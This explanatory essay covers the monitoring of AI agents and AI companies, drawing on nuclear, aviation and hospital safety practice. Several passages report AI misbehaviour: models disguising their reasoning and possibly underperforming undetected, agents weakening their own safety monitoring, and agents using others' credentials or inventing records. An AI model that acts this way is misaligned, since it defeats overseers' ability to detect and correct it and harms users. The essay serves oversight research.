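In a system card (a report on a model's safety tests) published in September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Astra could avoid detection in some adversarial tests, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model underperforming on purpose. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak said that monitors with access to both actions and reasoning still worked reliably. But OpenAI warned in the system card that similar declines in future models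 would soon leave it with much less confidence in its current monitoring.

One of its measurements was controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its reasoning should look like. Low controllability is reassuring because it suggests that a model would struggle to disguise its reasoning. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.5 Thinking had done so in 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%.

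The cause is disputed. OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to greater ability, since a stronger model can do more without writing its reasoning down. Its critics pointed to a press report that Astra used recurrent depth, in which a model processes the same text several times before it writes anything. After reading the press report, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that what it described might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in its current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

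Pachocki's reply makes the strongest version of the criticism less likely, but greater ability may not fully explain the decline in monitorability. Korbak said Astra's controllability had risen during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with previous models. If something in the training caused this, OpenAI may be able to reverse it. If greater ability alone caused the decline, each stronger model will probably be harder to monitor than the last. The UK's AI Security Institute did not complete its tests of Astra's monitorability in agent tasks, so it could not determine how serious the problem is for agents.

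Researchers also disagree about how much to rely on written reasoning. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI considers it too fragile a basis for long-term safety. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls it the best tool currently available and says losing it would be a major tragedy. Both could be right, since a company can make full use of the reasoning text while it remains informative and still develop monitors that don't depend on it.

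### Agents that change the monitoring

An agent that edits software or settings may be able to change the tools that monitor it, by mistake or on purpose. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its monitoring during ordinary engineering work (Engadget, *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*). Monitoring must therefore be set up so that agents cannot change it.

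The artificial sessions and independent counts described earlier can reveal that monitoring has stopped working, if they run on systems the agent can't reach. A company can also keep a protected copy of the approved settings and raise an alarm whenever the live settings differ. It should investigate every unexplained difference without waiting to learn whether the agent intended it, because sessions go unmonitored either way.

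### Design rules and their costs

The evidence on test recognition supports monitoring real use through copied records and keeping any mention of the monitor out of the agent's instructions and workspace. However, passive observation finds failures only after they happen, so companies also need to test deliberately for severe ones. OpenAI uses auditor agents that repeatedly alter tasks to find conditions that make a model misbehave. They have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Such a test can show that a failure is possible even if the model identifies it as a likely test, but a clean result in that case is weak evidence of safety.

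Keeping monitors out of training has a bigger drawback. If a company never trains on what its monitors find, it knowingly leaves faults in its model, and users bear the consequences. In the running example, the agent takes 50 unauthorised actions a month and the cheap check misses five. Suppose that training on the check's verdicts cut the unauthorised actions to ten a month but lowered the check's sensitivity to 60%. The check would then miss only four, and users would be exposed to far fewer unauthorised actions. But if training cut them only to 40 and lowered sensitivity to 50%, the check would miss 20. The company can't tell in advance which will happen, and those that remain may be the most serious.

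A reasonable compromise is to train on harm that people have confirmed from the AI's actions and their results, never on how its reasoning looks. The company would keep at least one monitor and the random audit solely for measurement. Even then, developers may gradually select models that the monitors can't read if they always release the version with the fewest flags, or if they turn each failure they catch into a test and improve the model's score on it.

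Monitors should examine both the agent's actions and its reasoning, but at least one monitor should see only the actions, because a plausible explanation can mislead a monitor that reads it. This adds computation, and actions alone may not reveal deliberate underperformance or a plan the agent has not yet carried out.

Denying agents access to the monitoring software slows its maintenance, because engineers increasingly use agents to repair it. A company can let agents propose changes and require a person to approve them, but this protects the monitoring only if the person reads each change first.

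## Watching the organisation from the inside

An engineer who must approve every change an agent proposes to the monitoring may read each one carefully at first. After a few quiet months, the same engineer may approve them at a glance, which removes a safeguard even though the AI system has not changed.

Many failures of AI systems begin in the organisation that runs them. For example, OpenAI staff used no misalignment monitors when they ran the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack, and managers released the sycophantic update of April 2025 even though some testers were uneasy about it. A company can look for weaknesses like these without reading users' conversations, but it has to observe its own staff, who may change their behaviour or stop speaking openly.

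### How small departures come to seem acceptable

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. It describes how people depart slightly from a rule, see no harm, and come to regard the departure as acceptable. Their next departure starts from the new standard. Before the accident, hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. Engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, until a seal failed completely.

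A run of good outcomes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a team skips a check before release 20 times and nothing goes wrong, the chance of harm each time could still be as high as 14%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Deadlines make the problem worse, because skipping the check saves an afternoon every time, while the harm comes rarely and often falls on someone else.

### Good indicators at a corroding reactor

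In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped to one side. More than six inches of steel should have held it in place. On 5 March, staff discovered that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten a hole through that steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed for that purpose, still held back the high-pressure water inside.

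The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appointed a task force to find out why nobody had prevented the damage. The *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* blames both the NRC and the plant's owner, FirstEnergy.

From April 2000, the NRC judged plants partly by coloured indicators, with green as the best rating. At Davis-Besse, the leakage indicator stayed green as long as the plant lost less than 0.5 gallons of coolant a minute from unknown sources, half the legal limit. The plant never exceeded that figure while the indicator was in use.

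Leakage at the plant rose about tenfold in the last four months of 1998 and reached 0.8 gallons a minute in 1999, before the indicator existed. Engineers then fixed a leaking relief valve, and the rate fell below 0.3. That would have counted as green, but it was still three to five times the plant's average for 1995 to 1998.

Physical signs were accumulating too:

- Boric acid coated the air coolers in the reactor building, and staff cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. As soon as they finished, the engineer responsible would start the paperwork for the next cleaning.
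- The radiation monitors that were supposed to detect leaks stopped working properly hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002, often because their filters clogged. Staff moved the points where the monitors sampled the air and installed extra air filters. In November 1999, a laboratory found rust in the clogged filters.
- Deposits on the vessel head grew and turned reddish brown. Staff took the colour as a sign that the deposits were old, when it should have told them that steel was corroding.

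The task force found that these symptoms had become part of "the normal routine of everyday plant operation". Staff put much more work into dealing with the symptoms than into finding the leak.

The paperwork also contained warnings. A 1996 problem report about the deposits stayed open for nearly three years, and staff closed it partly because they assumed dry boric acid would not corrode the vessel head. In April 2000, an engineer began a corrosion checklist and recommended a detailed inspection, but nobody completed the checklist. Some engineers told the task force that such checklists had little or no value.

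The NRC also missed chances to catch the problem. Its senior inspector at the plant learned of the deposits in spring 2000 but did not tell his supervisor. The next year, an inspection team used a list of brief summaries to choose which problem reports to examine, and did not choose the relevant reports. NRC managers considered Davis-Besse a good performer and were more concerned about other plants.

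These signs are easier to pick out in hindsight, because plants typically produce thousands of problem reports a year. But people could see at the time that staff kept cleaning the same coolers. The task force recommended that the NRC look into an indicator based on the number, duration and size of leaks that a plant had found but not repaired.

### Records that work already produces

An AI company can build similar indicators from its ticketing, release and alerting software.

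| Record | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue safety actions | The oldest ones keep getting older | Staff close an action without fixing the problem |
| Waived checks | Managers renew the same waiver repeatedly | Staff skip the check without asking for a waiver |
| Time to close an alert | It falls although the tools and caseload are the same | Averages leave out alerts that are still open |
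| Repeated repairs | The same symptom returns after each one | Each repair counts as a success |
| Periods with monitoring switched off | They become longer or more frequent | Nobody records the switch-off |

The company would collect these figures every month and compare each team's results with its past results and a fixed limit. Someone from outside the team would then check a few closed items to see whether the problems were gone.

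The average time to close an alert can mislead because it includes only closed alerts. Suppose a team closes 95 alerts in one day each and leaves another five open for 90 days. The average is one day. Including the ages of the open alerts raises it to about five and a half days, and reporting the age of the oldest open alert separately would show the problem even more clearly.

Work records can also show when a reassuring number is misleading. In the invented agent service, 40 real failures reach the reviewers each month. If careful reviewers began to hurry, the number they confirmed would fall from about 38 to about 24 and the queue would get shorter, even though the agent was behaving as before. The work records would reveal the hurrying, because the average review time would have dropped from 30 minutes to five.

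This method disturbs staff very little, since they do no extra work and nobody watches them do it. The records become less useful once managers reward good figures, because staff can close alerts fastest by not reading them. They also become more intrusive when a company uses them to rank individuals. Davis-Besse shows that ordinary records can contain early signs of a disaster, but one case, chosen because it went wrong, can't show how often the same signs would raise a false alarm.

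### Confidential reports of near misses

Some events leave no useful record unless the person involved describes them. In autumn 1974, an airline crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood their clearance and narrowly missed a mountaintop. Their airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

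The first event was a near miss, one that could have caused harm but did not. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, helps pay for the system but asked NASA to run it because people would report more freely to an agency that doesn't punish pilots.

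NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the procedure:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else involved in aviation sends in a report. A strip at the top has the sender's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they can send a warning without names to an organisation able to deal with it.
3. An analyst may telephone the sender to clarify what happened.
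4. NASA removes all identifying details and returns the strip to the sender as proof of the report. It later destroys the original.
5. Reports chosen for full analysis go into a public database, and NASA publishes lessons from some of them in a monthly newsletter.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains the legal protection. The FAA does not use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record it, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

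- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA states that nobody's confidentiality has been breached under NASA's management. The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. By April 2026, it had collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. This growth suggests that people trust the system, although online forms have also made reporting easier. NASA admits that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented.

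Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because some people report far more than others. The waiver also gives people more reason to report events that might get them into trouble. ASRS has no authority to fix problems itself, and NASA (2017) stresses that it is not a whistleblowing system.

The waiver covers only accidental violations, so a mechanic who deliberately skips a step because the whole crew skips it may not qualify. A system built on this model therefore protects people who report slips better than people who report the routine shortcuts that make up normalised deviance.

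An AI company could invite similar reports, for example from an engineer who stops an agent about to use the wrong customer's password. Removing names might not protect the engineer, because colleagues may know who was on duty. A system shared by several companies and run by a neutral organisation would make the people who report harder to identify. It would also pass warnings between competitors, which the airlines' systems didn't do in 1974.

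### Observation of normal work by colleagues

Airlines also use the Line Operations Safety Audit to find routine shortcuts. Trained observers, usually pilots themselves, sit in the cockpit's spare seat during ordinary flights. They note the hazards the crew meets, the errors it makes, and how it deals with both. The airline and its pilots agree beforehand that nobody will face discipline because of the observations. Observers record no names, and a crew can refuse to take part. Analysts and pilots check the notes together, the airline chooses a few problems to work on, and a later audit shows whether they have become less common.

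Observers can see errors that a crew corrects without noticing, as well as good practice, which nobody reports. In an AI company, a trusted engineer from another team could sit in on a release meeting or a shift of alert reviews. The engineer might notice that people approve a checklist before opening it, or that one experienced colleague quietly catches most of the mistakes.

The main weakness of the method is that people behave differently when someone is watching. This is often called the Hawthorne effect, and researchers have measured it in hospitals, where auditors check whether staff clean their hands.

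Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used an electronic system to record every use of soap and hand rub, and the auditors' locations, in two hospital units for eight months. Staff used each dispenser within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of sight at the same moment. The week before, staff had used those visible dispensers 1.07 times an hour. Use rose only after the auditors arrived, which makes a coincidence unlikely. Use did not change significantly inside patients' rooms, so the effect was confined to places where staff could see the auditor.

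*Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) found that, with an observer present, staff in a German intensive care unit cleaned their hands on 70% of the occasions when they should have. Dispenser counts dropped back to their usual level as soon as each session ended. The paper reduces the observed rate by 24% and estimates a true rate of about 53%. But it also reports averages of 3.9 uses per patient per hour with an observer and 2.6 without. The average without an observer is a third lower, which would put the true rate nearer 47%.

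*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports a similar gap in a São Paulo unit, where an electronic system recorded 70.6% compliance when human observers were present and 40.3% when they were not.

Secrecy doesn't solve the problem for long. Staff interviewed for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* described nurses who recognised auditors and warned their colleagues to wash their hands. Covert observation is also likely to damage trust once people discover it.

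Hand washing is quick and easy to do for show, so the effect may be smaller for complicated work such as investigating an alert. Still, a company should assume that staff work better on an observed shift than on a normal one. It can measure the difference as the hospitals did, by comparing ordinary records from shifts with and without an observer. If reviewers spend 25 minutes on a case when observed and ten otherwise (both figures are invented), they already know how to do a careful review, so more training would probably achieve little. The company should look at their workload and deadlines instead.

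### Staff surveys and protected channels

Surveys cover people whom no observer has visited. A useful survey consists of the same few specific questions every quarter. "Did you skip a required check last month because of a deadline?" reveals more than "Do we take safety seriously?", to which most people will give the polite answer. The company publishes results only for groups above a minimum size and tells staff what it has changed in response.

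Even an anonymous survey can make people nervous in a small company. A technique called randomised response gives them a reason to be honest. Each person tosses a coin in private. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission, but the company can still estimate the share *p* of people who skipped a check:

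share answering yes = *p*/2 + 1/4

If 30% answer yes, *p* is 10%. The extra privacy reduces precision. With 200 people, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, compared with four if everyone answered directly and honestly. The technique therefore suits large organisations and common problems.

Surveys measure what people are willing to say, which can change even when safety doesn't. Answers may get worse after a new manager encourages honesty, or better after the unhappiest staff leave. A falling response rate is itself a warning, because people who expect nothing to happen stop replying.

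A survey also can't be used to investigate a particular danger, so staff need a protected channel for concerns. The person who receives them should be outside the reporter's chain of management and able to reach the board. The reporter needs protection from retaliation, a reply by a fixed date and somewhere else to take the concern if the reply is inadequate. The channel must also work in practice. The task force at Davis-Besse found weaknesses in the plant's programme for employees' concerns, and that the NRC's guidance was too weak for inspectors to assess such programmes properly. The NRC was not satisfied that FirstEnergy had dealt with its organisational problems until 2009.

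### How punishment reduces reporting

Monitoring becomes punitive when people expect to suffer for an honest mistake or for reporting one. A smaller bonus or an embarrassing meeting may be enough to create that expectation. Monitoring can also become punitive gradually, for example when a company collects review times to detect overload and a manager later starts using them in appraisals.

Suppose staff at the invented agent service experience 40 near misses a month and report half of them. A manager then disciplines an engineer whose report revealed a mistake, and the reporting rate falls to 10%. The company now receives four reports a month instead of 20. Anyone who judges safety by the number of reports will see an 80% improvement, although near misses are as frequent as before and the company knows less about them.

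A rise in reports is just as ambiguous, because either a healthier safety culture or more hazards could produce it. According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA took the record number of ASRS reports in 2023 as a sign of a healthy safety culture. NASA may be right, but the number of reports alone can't confirm it.

A company can separate the two explanations by comparing reports with events it can count independently. If logs show that engineers stopped an agent mid-action ten times last month, and staff reported only one of these events when they used to report six in ten, staff have probably become less willing to report.

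The FAA's four conditions are useful because a pilot can read them before deciding whether to report. A company could publish a similar rule that protects people who report honest mistakes but doesn't excuse sabotage or deliberate concealment. If a whole team takes the same shortcut, the company should treat it first as a fault in how the work is set up, because punishing the one person who mentions it teaches everyone else to keep quiet.

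### Concerns that became public in autumn 2026

AI companies have promised their staff some of these protections. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on severe risks from its models, lets any employee report suspected violations through the company's process for raising concerns. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 lets staff report violations anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy. It also promises protection from retaliation and lets staff go to the board if the report concerns that officer. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to give employees who manage severe risks an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

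These rules describe procedures, but to judge whether the channels work, an outsider would need to know how many concerns staff raise, how long they wait for an answer and how often the company changes something as a result.

Several people left and took their concerns to the public instead. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. David Robinson later resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In his resignation essay, which thezvi quotes, Robinson argues that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and should run more like nuclear power stations or busy airports. In three and a half years, he had not knowingly met a colleague with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

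An internal channel is poorly suited to a complaint like this. Robinson mainly criticises the company for lacking a culture and a kind of expertise, so there may be no single violation to investigate. A channel can record the concern, but only senior managers can decide to hire different people or slow a release.

Some OpenAI employees responded publicly as individuals. Joshua Achiam called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct", and said safety practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Agreement from someone still at the company makes it harder to dismiss Robinson as a disgruntled former employee.

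Another exchange concerned iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models in stages and learning from their use. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, regretted helping to popularise the term because companies had taken it as permission to be sloppy. He objected to releasing products with known flaws when the company learned nothing new from doing so. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the practice had been a massive success, and that if it was now too dangerous to develop much larger models, companies would have learned this from iterative deployment. The practice Brundage criticised closely resembles normalised deviance, since a known flaw that causes no disaster in one release is easier to accept in the next.

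These departures don't show how common such concerns are, because satisfied employees have little reason to resign in public. Conversations with staff are the main basis for thezvi's view that Anthropic's safety culture is stronger than OpenAI's but still inadequate. An anonymous survey with the same questions at both companies would be better evidence.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers the week Robinson resigned, and thezvi writes that the company felt forced to do so. Even a justified dismissal can discourage reporting if colleagues believe it was punishment for speaking up. A company can reduce this risk by explaining what conduct led to the dismissal, as far as the law allows, and by letting someone independent review the decision.

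ANI reported that in September Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and that OpenAI pledged to do the same. These are outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its systems, documents and staff. Employees who don't trust an internal channel could take their concerns to these evaluators, but only if the company protects those conversations as well.

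## Inspection by outsiders who see only part

An embedded evaluator can see more of an AI company than almost any other outsider. Customers and journalists must rely on what the company publishes and how its service behaves, and researchers may also receive records the company has selected. Every arrangement leaves part of the company out of view, so readers of the results need to know what the outsiders could not see and who set those limits.

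### Four levels of access

| Access | Failures an outsider can see | What the company can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents and incident reports | Harm that someone outside noticed, and broken public promises | Near misses, and failures that harmed nobody outside |
| Queries to the public service | Bad answers, and unannounced changes to the model | Internal use, and the reasons for any change |
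| Selected records | Weak arguments, and claims that the evidence doesn't support | Whatever it leaves out of the selection |
| Supervised work inside the company | Gaps between written procedures and actual practice | Systems outside the agreed scope, and staff whom the evaluators can't meet |

Some reviews combine levels of access. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let it query the model, read the model's unedited chain of thought and see the company's written answers to a questionnaire about its own practices. METR could test the model's abilities itself, but had far less opportunity to check those answers. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the published account.

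Selected records are more useful when the outsiders can ask for more. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic risk report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for it and supplied a draft of an internal review. Questions can bring out matters that the company hadn't thought to include, although the company still writes the answers.

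METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on models and non-public information from four companies. A reader of the report commented that, according to one of its footnotes, a company could leave the process at any time without the public knowing. If the companies with the worst results were the most likely to leave, the published results would make the industry look safer than it is.

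### Incident databases and the news

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are public collections of failures that rely heavily on news reports. They disturb nobody's work, and an engineer can search them for failures to add to a company's own list. But a failure usually enters them only if someone notices it, connects it with an AI system and interests a journalist in it.

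This makes the databases a poor guide to how common different failures are. Suppose a public chatbot and an internal programming agent each cause 1,000 failures a year, and journalists report 2% of the chatbot's failures and 0.1% of the agent's. The database will contain 20 incidents for the chatbot and one for the agent. Trends are unreliable too, because journalists may lose interest in a type of failure once it is no longer new.

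California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that number, but if it is right, a database built from news stories would probably have missed most of the incidents.

In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue that governments should combine incident reports with data on how people use AI models and applications. An analyst with usage data could at least tell whether incidents had doubled because a system had become less safe or because twice as many people were using it.

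### Detecting an unannounced change to a model

Customers have no guarantee that the model behind an online service stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. An outsider can detect such changes by sending the same queries at intervals and comparing the answers.

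A single different answer proves little, because a model's output normally varies. The outsider has to compare distributions, meaning how often each answer occurs. The method in the 2026 study, called B3IT, reduces the number of queries by choosing prompts where the model is almost undecided between two next tokens:

1. The outsider sends many short prompts several times each and keeps those that don't always produce the same token. The study calls these border inputs.
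2. More queries show how often each token occurs, which gives a baseline.
3. The outsider repeats the same queries later and checks whether the proportions have changed by more than chance would explain.

Border inputs work because of a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Suppose that the model gives its two leading tokens scores that differ by *d*, and that the temperature is *T*. Ignoring all other tokens, the chance of the first one is:

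chance of first token = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*/*T*))

If the scores are equal, each token has a 50% chance. Suppose an update raises the first token's score by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, its chance rises to 50.5%, and an outsider would need about 40,000 queries to see a shift of two standard errors. At a temperature of 0.01, its chance rises to 88%, so 50 queries would produce the first token about 44 times instead of 25, a difference that is very unlikely to be random.

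On a benchmark of small changes to models, B3IT detected changes about as well as methods that also require the model's token probabilities. It cost one-thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the output. At that price, an outsider could check a service every day for roughly what a monthly check would otherwise cost. Anyone checking that often needs to use one of the sequential tests described earlier, or false alarms will accumulate.

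Other methods compare ordinary text. *You've Changed* (2025) measures linguistic features of many answers and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of answers were under 100 words last month and 55% are this month, the gap at that length is 15 percentage points. With 200 answers from each month, a gap above about 13.6 points is significant at the 5% level. The paper proposes that developers share the cost of this testing through community observatories, which would collect answers from many services.

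If the model's weights are public, an outsider can run a genuine copy and compare it with the service. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that ranks the service's answer to each prompt among several answers from the genuine copy. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so a surplus of very high or very low ranks over many prompts suggests a substitute. The test detected compressed versions of a model, harmful retraining and complete replacement.

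All these methods can show that something has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. They can also miss changes that affect few requests. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of requests to one model. A set of 50 independent queries would have had a 33% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and one unusual answer would not have stood out. A provider that recognises the test queries could send them to the old model, so outsiders should mix in new prompts that resemble ordinary use.

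### How nuclear inspectors work with limited access

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with partial access for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert material from civilian sites to weapons. Its inspectors can't measure everything or stay everywhere, so they combine several methods:

- They compare the operator's records with the material, choosing at random which items to measure.
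- They arrive at short notice. Under the agency's Model Additional Protocol of 1997, the notice is normally at least 24 hours, but it can be as little as two when they are already inspecting the site.
- Between visits, cameras record what happens in important areas, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.
- In sensitive places they accept managed access. The state may cover equipment or switch off screens, but the inspectors must still be able to establish that no undeclared material is there.

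An AI company could seal its logs by sending inspectors a hash of the day's log each night. The hash would reveal nothing about the log's contents. If the inspectors later asked for the log, they could compute its hash again and compare the two, since any alteration would almost certainly produce a different hash. A matching hash would show that nobody had changed the log since that night, but not that the log was complete to begin with.

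Random selection also misses anything left off the list it draws from. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited declared material at Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre while secret weapons work went on elsewhere on the same site. No method of sampling the declared inventory could have found that work. Inspectors of an AI company therefore need an independent way to check its list of systems, such as comparing it with the company's bills for computing power.

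### Choosing which of 40 teams to inspect

A hypothetical company has 40 teams that operate AI agents. Four of the teams regularly skip a required safety check, and outside inspectors have time to visit eight teams each quarter. If the company chooses the eight and knows which teams skip the check, it can leave out all four.

If the inspectors draw the eight teams at random, all four offending teams have to be among the 32 that they don't draw for the problem to stay out of sight. The chance of this is:

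(32/40) × (31/39) × (30/38) × (29/37) ≈ 39%

The draw therefore includes at least one offending team 61% of the time. Whether the inspectors find anything depends on how much notice they give. Suppose that with two weeks' notice, three out of four offending teams put their records in order and follow the rules until the visit is over, so the inspectors recognise the problem in 25% of the offending teams they visit. Also suppose that without notice, they recognise it in 90%.

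| Choice of teams | Notice | Chance of finding a problem in one quarter | Chance over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the company, avoiding the four | Any | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Two weeks | 19% | 56% |
| Random | None | 56% | 96% |

Eight visits without notice are as effective as 32 visits with notice, so surprise inspection can be less intrusive overall even though each visit is more disruptive. The yearly figures assume that the inspectors draw again from all 40 teams every quarter. If they left out recently visited teams, those teams would know that they wouldn't be inspected for a while.

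Advance notice of an inspection matters less for evidence a team can't rewrite, such as six months of sealed logs, than for a checklist it can tidy in an hour. The inspectors could therefore announce interviews in advance, so that the right people are present, but wait until the day to choose which records to examine.

### Unannounced visits to hospitals

A surprise visit prevents preparation, but people still know they are being watched once the inspectors arrive. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) studied this effect at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, comparing older patients admitted during an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after.

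Among patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the gap to 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, the death rate was 5.93% for patients admitted during inspections and 6.41% for those admitted in other weeks.

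Hospitals could not choose the week, which makes it less likely that healthier patients explain the difference. But the uncertainty range for the adjusted gap was 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points, so the average effect may be very small. The study also couldn't identify what staff did differently.

The result means that even a surprise visit may show an inspector an organisation at its best. Records from the weeks before the visit are better evidence of normal practice, because staff produced them without knowing an inspector would arrive.

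### Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they inspect

Inspectors may also have reasons to overlook problems. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to commission yearly pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in an experiment with 473 plants.

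Some plants stayed under the old system. The others got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

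The experiment is strong evidence because chance decided which plants got the new system. But it tested several changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone and how much from central payment or the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than the quality of an argument about AI risk.

AI companies choose their own evaluators too, but they do not always pay them. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Such an evaluator has less to gain from a favourable report than a paid auditor does, but it still needs the company's goodwill to continue its research.

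### The commitments of September 2026 and the pilot at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators and wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the companies' negotiations who said that on 5 October both were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed this description of its talks, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports.

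Two earlier reviews at OpenAI show what on-site access had involved until then. In the first, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

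The second was a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. Both researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

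OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had redacted anything. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities they found in the safeguards it uses in production, but METR and Redwood Research have not verified this. A short return visit could settle whether the vulnerabilities are fixed, and would need no more access than the first visit.

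The pilot did produce a useful measure of coverage. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, the evaluators estimated that the monitoring applied to 75–94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as capable. This doesn't contradict the 99.9% OpenAI claimed in March, which was for an earlier date and covered only internal coding sessions. But the evaluators chose a wider category than OpenAI, which had chosen one where coverage was nearly complete.

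### Two METR reviews of one Anthropic report

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report and describes the October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication review.

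*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, says in a heading that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. A review based on the company's own report can test whether its argument is coherent, but is unlikely to reveal an incident that the report leaves out.

Anthropic gave METR the private report and extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the redactions mattered to METR's conclusions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

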